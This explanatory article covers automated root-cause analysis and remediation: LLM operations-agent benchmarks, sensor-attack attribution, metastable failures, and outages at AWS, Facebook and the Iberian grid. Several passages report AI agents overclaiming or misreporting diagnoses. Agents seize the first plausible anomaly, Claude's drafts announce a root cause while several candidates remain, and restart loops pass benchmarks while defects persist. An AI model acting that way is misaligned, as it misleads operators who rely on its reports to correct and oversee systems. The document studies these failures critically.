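Many programs automate this search with a *dependency graph*, a map with an arrow from each service to the services it calls. A common technique is related to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker follows the arrows, favoring services that look abnormal, and the program ranks services by how often the walker ends up at each. Suppose the walker goes from the storefront to the payment service 80% of the time and to the catalogue 20% of the time. From the payment service, it goes to the database 90% of the time and to a fraud check 10% of the time. It then reaches the database in $0.8\times0.9=72\%$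 of walks. The database has logged no errors, but the walker favors it because its response times have changed. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes GALA, a system that produces such a ranking and then has language models reorder it. The software company Atlassian also combines a map of its services with metrics, logs and traces to produce ranked hypotheses, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026).

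A method that traces faults through the call graph can only identify components that appear in the graph. When a database's disk is failing, the method can at best identify the database, because the disk isn't a service that other services call. Automatically restarting the database on the same disk won't fix the problem. Shared machines cause the same difficulty. If a nightly backup slows every program on a machine, including the payment service, the method can't trace the slowdown to the backup because the graph doesn't connect the two.

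### Which came first

Other methods rely on timing. The simplest compares each measurement with its average before the failure and ranks the measurements by how many standard deviations they have moved. *Change-point* methods estimate when each measurement's behaviour changed, because a cause should change before its effects. This works for a slow memory leak but works poorly when a fault crosses five services in two seconds and the monitoring system collects data once a minute, because all five then change in the same reading. Sensitive measurements also cross a threshold earlier than sluggish ones, regardless of which is closer to the fault.

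*Causal discovery* tries to infer the arrows from the data. One old test, Granger causality, asks whether the past of $X$ improves a forecast of $Y$ that already uses the past of $Y$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_t\mid Y_{<t},X_{<t})<\operatorname{Var}(Y_t\mid Y_{<t}).$$

If the failing disk lengthens a queue ten seconds before it slows payments, the queue passes this test, even though emptying it may not speed up payments. Other algorithms delete the arrow between two measurements if the link between them disappears once a third is known. In the shop's record, these algorithms would correctly delete the arrow from overload to slow payments, but only if somebody had measured the disk.

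Bi and colleagues tested how well automatic methods find the cause of a failure, using 90 failures from eight public data sets, most with simulated faults. They counted how often each method's first answer named the right service, replica or machine. Seven statistical and causal methods were right between 6% and 39% of the time, while a random ranking was right 5.5% of the time. The best, at 38.9%, was the simple one that counts standard deviations, which in effect looks for the most extreme symptom. It found 55% of faults in single replicas, where a shortage of memory or processing power shows up in the replica's own readings, but only 34% of faults in whole services.

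Earlier studies often reported much better results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) suggests this is partly because popular test sets are so simple that they may make methods look better than they are. The paper's replacement test set has 1,430 failures, chosen from 9,152 deliberately injected faults, and includes faults that spread in more complicated ways.

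### Agents that test explanations

Unlike a fixed calculation, an operations agent can choose what to measure next. Ideally it lists several explanations, works out what each predicts, and runs a query for which the predictions differ. For example, if payments are slow, it can check the number of distinct customers, which should have risen if the cause is a rush of customers but stayed flat if retries are driving up the number of requests.

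Palcuie gave an example from New Year's Eve, when errors were rising in the part of Claude's service that handles images. The model found the failing code, saw that it had been running for weeks, and investigated why it was failing only now. Roughly 200 accounts had all begun sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts created at a steady nine a minute, and the model concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug. Rolling back the latest release, the obvious mitigation for a sudden run of errors, would not have removed the faulty code, because it was weeks old.

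Bi and colleagues found that language models diagnosed the 90 pooled failures best when given few instructions. They tried three simple set-ups: a single request containing a summary of the telemetry, an agent that writes database queries, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With three mid-priced models of autumn 2026 (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), the first answer was right in 65% to 77% of cases on average. Five published agents with built-in diagnostic procedures reached 16% to 53% on the same models. The procedures sometimes caused the errors. One agent could only choose among its built-in steps, so it missed the decisive log line when the procedure it had selected had no step for reading logs. With stronger models, the simple set-ups reached 74% to 87%. More reasoning time changed accuracy by a few points at most and could make a diagnosis take seven times as long.

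Zhang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that a single agent is overwhelmed by accumulated data and settles on an explanation before finding the root cause, because each further step takes time. Their system assigns a separate agent to each step of a request and runs the agents in parallel. It beat the next best method on their tests by about 7.5%. The two results don't directly conflict, because Bi and colleagues left this system out of their comparison, citing the roughly 90 cents and up to an hour it needed for each case. An hour is also too long for an action meant to save ten minutes of downtime.

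Even 87% overstates how often such an agent would diagnose a live failure correctly. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and discarded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. They also dropped cases with several faults at once. An operator can't discard incidents that way. Naming the component is only part of a diagnosis. Some tasks in OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, also require the time the fault began and its type. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that the best complete scores on OpenRCA before July 2026 ranged from 34% to 47%, depending on the system under test, though the diagnostic system that achieved them used an older model, DeepSeek-V3.

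### Diagnosis and mitigation on a live system

These tests use recorded data, so none of them shows what happens when an agent acts on its diagnosis. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 90 problems on running systems managed by Kubernetes. For each problem, the software installs an application such as a hotel-booking site, sends it customer traffic and introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port or a faulty disk. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it reaches. A human expert agreed with the model's verdict in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The agent then tries to correct the problem, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the application has recovered.

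They tested Stratus, a research agent that some of them had built, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. They also tested two general coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without *noise* and three times with it. The noise consisted of two harmless disturbances every five minutes, such as a replica restarting or a few lost packets. The table gives percentages of runs, first without noise and then with it.

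| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Mitigation after a correct diagnosis | Mitigation after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 89.2 → 77.0 | 61.5 → 44.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 67.9 → 69.9 | 21.7 → 24.6 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 83.6 → 85.8 | 54.1 → 60.4 |
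| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 76.2 → 77.5 | 34.6 → 39.1 |

Across all these conditions, mitigation succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Combining the columns shows that between 16% and 36% of the successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis. A record of successful corrections is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent understands failures.

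The gap between the last two columns probably exaggerates how much a diagnosis helps. An easy problem is more likely to be both diagnosed and corrected, so correct diagnoses and successful fixes would tend to occur together even if the agent ignored its diagnosis. The success rate after a wrong diagnosis also reflects more than luck. Clark and colleagues saw agents match a symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding it, but they also saw agents notice that the failure persisted, form a new explanation and try again. On the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo one attempt before making the next, which Clark and colleagues credit for its high mitigation rate. In production, each attempt would have changed a system that customers were using.

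The agents' average time to a mitigation ranged from about six minutes for Codex to 22 for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, counting failed runs that timed out as 30 minutes each. An engineer who answers within ten minutes and knows the system may well be faster.

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every pair, mostly by about ten points. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to a tendency among all the agents to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. In one problem, the front end of an online shop was missing a setting. Stratus blamed a different program's low memory limit and raised it in the mitigation phase. Claude Code blamed the tracing software. Neither agent inspected the front end in any run.

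In another problem, somebody had changed a database password, so a service that depended on the database kept crashing. The agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but couldn't log in, which fits a wrong password but not a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still settled on memory. It already had the decisive measurement, but read it as support for the explanation it had written down first.

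The agents did worst on 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without background noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and corrected 64% of the problems from older benchmarks but only 18% of the new ones. The rates were 61% and 28% for Claude Code, and 58% and 15% for Codex. Each rate for the new problems is based on 39 runs, so chance plays a large part. Claude Code even scored higher with noise (49%) than without it.

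One of the new problems was a disk that returned occasional read errors, like the failing disk under the shop's database. No agent blamed the disk in any of the nine runs that Clark and colleagues describe. The agents instead blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or careless error handling in the application. None proposed reading the machine's disk diagnostics, which engineers routinely check.

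Other problems involved *metastable* failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Each combined a bad setting, which the traces revealed, with a limit on memory or processing power that produced no error message. The agents usually found the bad setting, but none recognised that it was acting in combination with the limit. In the one run in which Codex found the limit, it dismissed the setting as a side effect. In another run, an agent noticed an unexplained delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and wrongly concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. It proposed correcting this rule, which did not exist, and never restarted the programs, which would have helped to stop the overload from sustaining itself.

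### Right answers with weak evidence

All of the models that Clark and colleagues tested have successors. The results of Bi and colleagues suggest that newer models name the right component more often, but those models worked on recorded data and did not have to correct anything. They may still stop at the first plausible anomaly, and an operator can find out only by examining how an agent reached its conclusions.

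In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors caused by bad reasoning from errors caused by bad data. They ran 48,000 simulated failures, giving six open models ready-made alerts and an explicit map of the system so that the models didn't have to search through raw telemetry. The models still made reasoning errors of 16 recurring types, some of which predicted a wrong final answer. Better monitoring alone will therefore not eliminate wrong diagnoses.

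In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 full investigations by agents. They traced by hand how each fault had spread from service to service, then checked whether the agents had followed that path. Accuracy fell as the path grew longer. Agents that failed had left out evidence, misread it or claimed more than it supported. In one case, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its metrics, then went back and blamed the service with the visible symptom. Lu and colleagues then added two checks, one that ties an agent's claims to data and one that verifies its conclusion. These raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and the test.

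Agents can also be right without establishing why. OpenRCA 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, records the steps by which each fault spread. Lu and colleagues cite its finding that agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from fault to symptom only 61.5% of the time. *DataTrace* (2026) reports the same pattern among programming agents, where up to 23% of runs that passed their tests reached a correct repair through a chaotic or unchecked process.

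A correct diagnosis that isn't based on evidence does no immediate harm, but the agent's success rate may not carry over when the system changes. An agent that blames the database because databases are often at fault will do well until the company replaces its database, and the operator couldn't predict the drop in accuracy from the agent's past scores.

### Which sensor is lying?

Finding a faulty instrument ought to be easier in an industrial plant than in a large cloud service, because a plant has fewer components and physical laws connect them. A common kind of detector learns to predict every reading from recent ones and raises an alert when the total error is too large. The alert shows only that something is wrong somewhere in the plant. *Attribution* methods then try to identify the sensor or actuator (a pump or valve) responsible.

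The simplest way to find the cause of an anomaly is to pick the reading the model predicted worst. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, found little evidence behind this method. One earlier study had evaluated it on ten of the 32 attacks in a data set from a water-treatment system in Singapore, and another on two attacks. They tested it and eight other methods on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators, some in real water systems and others in a simulated chemical plant. The simplest method performed poorly. More complex methods did better, but only if they analysed the data from the moment the manipulation began.

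An automatic system can't count on having that moment. Fung and colleagues found that detectors tend to raise the alert either immediately, when the manipulated reading has barely moved, or long afterwards, when the effects have spread through the plant. Attributions were inaccurate at both times. Small manipulations and those of on-off devices were the hardest to trace to their source. Combining several methods worked better than using any one alone, and they see promise in using attribution for work that doesn't have to happen in real time. That would help an engineer investigating an incident the next day, but it is of little use to a controller that has to act immediately.

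The false reading may not be the one that looks strange, as with the chemical reactor's faulty pressure sensor. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack in which someone fixes a tank's level sensor at a constant low value, so the control program lets the tank overflow. The level reading stays steady, while pumps, valves and flows elsewhere behave strangely.

Later methods try to take such connections into account. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises standard methods for scoring each measurement on its own and models pairs of sensors and actuators instead. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, improve on a test that replaces one sensor's readings with normal ones and sees how far the alarm score falls. For sensor $j$ and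 a stretch of readings $W$ with alarm score $f(W)$, they calculate

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(W)-f\big(W\text{ with }j\text{ replaced from normal period }k\big)\right].$$

Older versions replace a sensor's reading with one from any normal period. If a pump is running, they may insert a flow reading from when the pump was off, which creates a new impossible combination and a misleading score. Mishra and colleagues instead choose $K$ normal periods in which the other sensors had readings similar to their current ones. This gave better results than earlier methods on the same water-treatment data. But they count a manipulated sensor as found if it is among the top three, five or ten candidates, which suits a person checking a shortlist better than a program that has to act on a single candidate.

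### Acting without a diagnosis

A float switch at the top of the tank, wired directly to the pump, would prevent the overflow without anyone having to identify the faulty sensor. Experienced engineers argue for the same approach in cloud services. During an outage, they recommend moving the load to another data centre or reverting the last change, and looking for the cause afterwards. If they are right, an automatic system doesn't need much of the diagnosis that agents find so hard.

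The argument is sound when one action works for every likely cause. If $P(i)$ is the probability of cause $i$, and $S_a$ is the set of causes for which action $a$ works, then

$$q(a)=\sum_{i\in S_a}P(i).$$

Suppose an outage in one data centre has a 35% chance of being caused by a failing machine, 25% by a network fault, 20% by a power problem, 15% by a bad release and 5% by a rush of customers. The cause is uncertain, but failing over to the other data centre works for the first three, so it has an 80% chance of being the right action. Evidence that distinguishes a machine failure from a network fault doesn't help decide whether to fail over. Evidence about whether the problem is local does, because a bad release is probably running in the other data centre too, and a rush of customers would move there with the rest of the traffic. The pumping station's protective relay is the extreme case,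 since one action suits every likely cause.

Reverting the last change works in fewer situations than its popularity suggests. Palcuie recommends it if rollbacks are easy, and says to check whether errors fall afterward. But Palcuie also describes a company where releases, settings and scheduled jobs change all the time. When asked what changed there, Claude tends to announce a root cause when it has found three candidates.

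Reverting the latest change is less reliable at companies that make changes more often. Suppose a recent change causes half of all failures, and the failure appears at a random moment within 15 minutes of it. If the company makes ten unrelated changes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, a script that reverts the latest change from the past 15 minutes will pick the one that caused the failure about 86% of the time that it acts. At 100 unrelated changes a day, about one falls in each 15-minute window, and the script is right only 38% of the time. Under the earlier figures, with a wrong action doing harm of 100, the break-even confidence was 77%, so the script could run without approval at the first company but not at the second. The larger company could recover much of the difference with a simple diagnostic step, considering only changes to the failing service and the services it depends on.

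Timing alone would also miss changes that take effect slowly or go unnoticed for hours. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer learned at ten in the evening that about 44 tests of a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on an optional feature that morning, a change that was probably no longer the most recent by evening.

A mitigation that needs no diagnosis can also hide the lack of one. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that restarts things in a loop can "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, because the restart clears the alert while the defect remains. If an agent then writes the incident report, its guess at the cause can come to be treated as fact. Palcuie says that Claude's drafts jump too quickly to a single root cause, and warns against feeding unchecked reports back to the model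 as lessons from past incidents. Palcuie's team now tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until a person has filled every gap.

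## How a corrective action can spread the failure

Removing or restarting one component changes how much work its neighbours have to do. The same action can be harmless at four in the morning but close the online shop at noon. The harm of a wrong action, $H$, therefore varies, although the rule for acting or asking treated it as a fixed number.

### Load moves to whatever is left

Suppose the shop has ten servers that can each answer 100 requests a second. Together they receive 850, so each runs at 85% of capacity. Two false alarms then lead a script to remove two healthy servers. The other eight now receive about 106 requests a second each, or 106% of capacity. In general, removing $k$ of $n$ servers that run at a fraction $u$ of their capacity raises the load on the rest to

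$$u'=\frac{un}{n-k},$$

which stays below 100% only while $k<n(1-u)$. At 85%, the shop can lose one server. At 40%, it can lose five.

Losing just one server already slows responses. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is proportional to $1/(1-u)$, where $u$ is utilization, so going from 85% to 94.4% utilization makes the average response time 2.7 times as long.

With two servers gone, the queue grows by 50 requests a second. After 32 seconds, 1,600 requests are waiting, which is two seconds of work for the remaining eight servers. Suppose the script removes any server that takes more than two seconds to answer a test request, and that test requests wait in the same queue as customers' requests. All eight servers then fail the test at about the same time, and the script removes them all, even though none of the ten ever had a fault. The eight failed the test because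 the first two removals had overloaded them.

When a power line disconnects, its current shifts to the other lines at once, with no queue to absorb the excess. In July 2021, a wildfire led to the loss of the eastern corridor between France and Spain, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July*. The western and central corridors became overloaded, and overload protection tripped a line on the French side. This kept the line from overheating but removed one of the few remaining paths. The two countries' networks then fell out of step and separated completely.

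### Failures that outlast their cause

Retries, which tripled the traffic when the disk under the payment database failed, help if a message got lost but make an overload worse.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A client repeated each unanswered request every four steps. The server caught up after a mild surge in requests but never did after a severe one, even though the load from customers had returned to 30 requests per step.

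A short calculation shows why. If $B$ requests are waiting and the client repeats each of them every $T$ steps, retries add $B/T$ requests per step. With a capacity of $s$ and a normal load of $r$, the server falls further behind when

$$r+\frac{B}{T}>s,\quad\text{or}\quad B>(s-r)\,T.$$

Here the limit is $(35-30)\times4=20$ waiting requests. A surge that leaves 60 waiting produces 15 retries per step, which raises the total load to 45, above the server's capacity of 35. Without retries, the server's spare capacity would have cleared those 60 requests in 12 steps. The server also wastes capacity on duplicates of requests it has already answered.

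*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for this kind of collapse, in which a feedback loop outlasts its trigger, such as a surge in traffic or the loss of some machines. In an ordinary overload, throughput recovers once the surge ends (Haeberlen, 2025, *Modeling Metastability*). The feature that sustains the loop is often one that engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

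Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, looked for metastable failures in public incident reports from many organisations. They classified both the trigger and the sustaining effect by whether they added load or reduced capacity. A corrective action can trigger a failure, as when removing two servers reduces capacity, or sustain one, as when retries add load. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

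A restart can also add load. Suppose the shop's catalogue receives 10,000 queries a second and its cache answers 90% of them, leaving 1,000 for the database. Immediately after a restart the cache is empty, so the database gets all 10,000. If the database can't answer them, the cache stays empty and the overload continues. Yet restarting is one of the few reliable ways to end a metastable failure, because it empties the queues. Whether a restart helps may depend on whether anyone holds back incoming work while the system starts up.

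Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the order of the work needs to change, but that operators usually treat the symptom by turning customers away. The server could answer new requests before repeated ones. The client could wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff). With 60 requests waiting, a 16-step interval between attempts would reduce the total load to 33.75, and the server could catch up.

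Finding these loops in advance is harder. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable, but such models can only contain the interactions that an engineer thought to include.

### Controllers that work against each other

Many automatic devices may react to the same signal. On 18 May 2025, high voltage in North Macedonia's grid tripped every transformer between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks, causing a national blackout. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, traced the blackout to running the grid above its voltage limit (ENTSO-E, 2026). As with the 100 server restarts that relied on one measurement, the harm came from all the transformers tripping together.

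Controllers with different goals can also undo each other's work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which a data centre's air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, but the load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated it as idle and assigned it more work, so it overheated again. Both programs worked as designed, but they affected each other through temperature, which software designers rarely model.

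The main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that it was working. If the heartbeat stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. Then several servers crashed. The others became too busy to send heartbeats on time, so the manager put them to sleep too.

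Servers went to sleep quickly but took longer to wake, because waking one meant setting up virtual machines. Capacity therefore fell before it rose. The newly woken servers were overloaded, missed their own heartbeats and went to sleep too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The missing heartbeat was a reasonable sign of a crash, and replacing a crashed server is the right response. But a server that is too busy to send a heartbeat is still doing useful work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that doesn't need to distinguish the two. It wakes a replacement first and delays the sleep command by

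$$d_{\text{sleep}}>d_{\text{wake}}+T,$$

where $d_{\text{wake}}$ is the time a server needs to wake up and $T$ is how long the manager waits for a heartbeat. If waking takes three minutes and $T$ is 30 seconds, the delay must exceed three and a half minutes. They proved that the number of active servers then recovers, provided that crashed servers eventually return and that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The proof covers a model of the platform's manager, not its production software.

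### A failover that removed working capacity

An automatic action can start an outage or enlarge one that began for another reason. The harm it causes is the whole outage in the first case and only the added part in the second. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 includes both kinds. The times below are in Pacific Daylight Time and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region.

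Many other AWS services depend on the database DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. One AWS program creates plans that list which load balancers each name should lead to. Three independent copies of another program update DNS to match these plans.

That night, one of the copies was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region, another copy had entered a much newer plan, and the late copy overwrote that plan with its own older one. The other copy had meanwhile begun its routine clean-up, and it deleted the older plan because it was many generations out of date. The deletion removed every address from the entry.

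From 11:48 PM, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address found none. The automation could no longer apply any plan, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand. They had identified the problem by 12:38 AM and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM.

Automation started this part of the outage. Its two rules, to never replace a new plan with an older one and to delete outdated plans, were each sensible. But the age check was out of date by the time the late copy acted on it, and the clean-up deleted a plan that was in use. Repeating the check just before the change would have prevented the outage, as would confirming that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

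After DynamoDB recovered, problems continued in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 has a manager that must hold a current *lease* on each physical machine before it can start a new virtual server there. Renewing a lease depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them across the whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM, three hours after the database recovered, the manager held all its leases again.

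New virtual servers could now start, but the system that sends them their network settings also had a backlog. AWS's Network Load Balancer put some of them into service before their settings arrived. Health checks sometimes alternated between failing and passing even though the equipment was healthy. The health-check system removed equipment from DNS after each failure and returned it after the next pass.

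This switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover away from entire *availability zones*, the separate groups of data centres that make up a region. The failover took working capacity out of service, leaving some applications without enough, and their customers saw connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the health-check failures at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, the healthy equipment returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. The errors ended before the original disturbance did, since the system that distributed network settings didn't return to normal until 10:36 AM. This timing is strong evidence that the failover was causing the errors. Engineers turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM.

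The failover rule treated the late health checks as a sign that the zone was failing. A power failure in the zone could produce the same readings, and in that case moving traffic away would be right. The rule needed data on whether the health-check system was overloaded and whether the other zones could carry the traffic. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover.

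Other automatic repairs started but could not finish. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks triggered the termination of virtual servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand. EC2 could not reliably start new ones, so parts of Lambda ran short of capacity. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired, but these replacements stalled for the same reason and left some customers' databases unusable. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. Both automations should have checked whether a new machine could start before removing an old one.

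### Name servers that withdrew together

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* summarises the company's technical account. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres, disconnected all of it. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

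Facebook's name servers, which answer DNS queries about its sites, then lost contact with the data centres. Each name server advertises a route to itself so that other networks know where to send their queries. The servers followed a rule to withdraw these routes if they could not reach the data centres, as ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* explains. Other networks then had no way to reach the name servers.

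The rule makes sense when only one location loses its connection. If a broken cable isolates one group of name servers, they may give out stale addresses, so it's better for queries to go to another location that is still connected. But when the backbone failed, every location lost its connection at once and withdrew its route. A name server could not distinguish a break in its own connection from a failure of the whole backbone. Each location should have kept its route if no other location was still answering, but checking that would have required information from outside the backbone.

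Automation didn't start this outage, although an automatic safeguard failed to prevent it. How much the withdrawal enlarged the outage is less clear. According to ThousandEyes, the command had already cut the data centres off from each other and from the internet, so many users couldn't have reached the servers even with the correct addresses. The clearest additional harm was to other networks. Devices kept requesting addresses that no longer existed, and Krebs on Security (2021) reported an estimate from Bill Woodcock, director of the Packet Clearing House, that stray DNS traffic rose by 40% worldwide. Many organisations unconnected to the fault had slow or disrupted networks.

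### Generators that raised the voltage by leaving

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. This was the first European blackout in which rising voltage caused the cascading failure.

Voltage in a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Generators can absorb it, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect to the grid to lower the voltage. If a generator disconnects while absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises at every nearby plant.

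Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes before the blackout, at 12:03 and 12:19, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. By 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and operators had to switch the rest by hand.

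Several large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW in total. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less as the voltage was rising. The cascade followed within a minute.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
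| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opens the alternating-current lines to France | Cascade continues |
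| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | Total collapse |

During the first minute, net demand on local grids also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels were disconnecting.

The transformer near Granada linked several power plants to the transmission grid. Its protection tripped because the voltage was too high on the plants' side, which normally runs at 220 kV. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the voltage on the grid side was 417.9 kV, which is within the usual European limit of 420 kV. Disconnecting was a reasonable way to protect the plants, because overvoltage can destroy equipment. But it also stopped them from absorbing reactive power, an effect the local rule did not account for.

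Operators may have had a gentler remedy, which was to adjust the transformers' taps, the settings that fix the ratio between the voltages on the two sides. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, reports that railway transformers in Zaragoza had earlier tripped while the grid's own voltage was in range. It inferred that their owner had been too slow to adjust the taps.

Knowing the grid-side voltage would not have prevented every trip, because the safety margin was so small. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of 5 kV at most. The expert panel found some plants with thresholds below the required level, and others that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. When the plants' owners chose these settings, they needed to know how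 neighbouring plants would respond to the same voltage and what the combined effect of the disconnections would be.

When generators disconnect, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic *load shedding* cuts off some customers as a last resort to restore the balance. It worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop the collapse. It was designed to correct frequency, not voltage, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that it can worsen an overvoltage. Cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which can raise the voltage further. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that heavier spinning machines, which slow changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

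The companies involved disagree about where the main fault lay. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of overvoltage settings at the networks that connect power plants, to prevent "incorrect disconnections". A review by the research institute EPRI, paid for by the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa, treats repeated disconnections as symptoms of poor voltage control across the system. Both sides have an interest in the answer. The panel found both problems and did not assign blame.

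Its evidence also has gaps. The panel's factual report of October 2025 could not explain most of the disconnections after Granada, including the two near Badajoz. The final report explained more of them, but pv magazine notes that missing data left the cause of some unknown. The voltage was already rising before the transformer tripped, so automatic protection did not start the disturbance. But its disconnections raised the voltage further, turning a high voltage that customers would hardly have noticed into a blackout. Only 22 seconds passed between the trip at Granada and the loss of step with Europe, and the reactors that could have lowered the voltage were off and had to be switched on manually.

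Some of the missing information was available before that day. EPRI found that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected plants and customers in Spain during normal operation. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip, even on a quiet day, because each one may reveal a wrong setting before it causes many plants to disconnect at once.

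## Limits set before an action runs

A limit on what an automatic system may do still works when the system has misread the situation. The script that removed all ten of the online shop's servers would have done little damage if a rule had let it remove only one. But every limit also delays or prevents some corrections that would have worked, so some faults last longer.

### Lists of permitted actions

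The simplest limit is a closed list of permitted actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system in which a language model reads alerts about possible intruders and may choose among six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account or run a script from a fixed template. The model supplies only the target, such as the address. A separate program checks the target's format and writes the command. That program also caps the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a pause before the same rule can act on the same target again.

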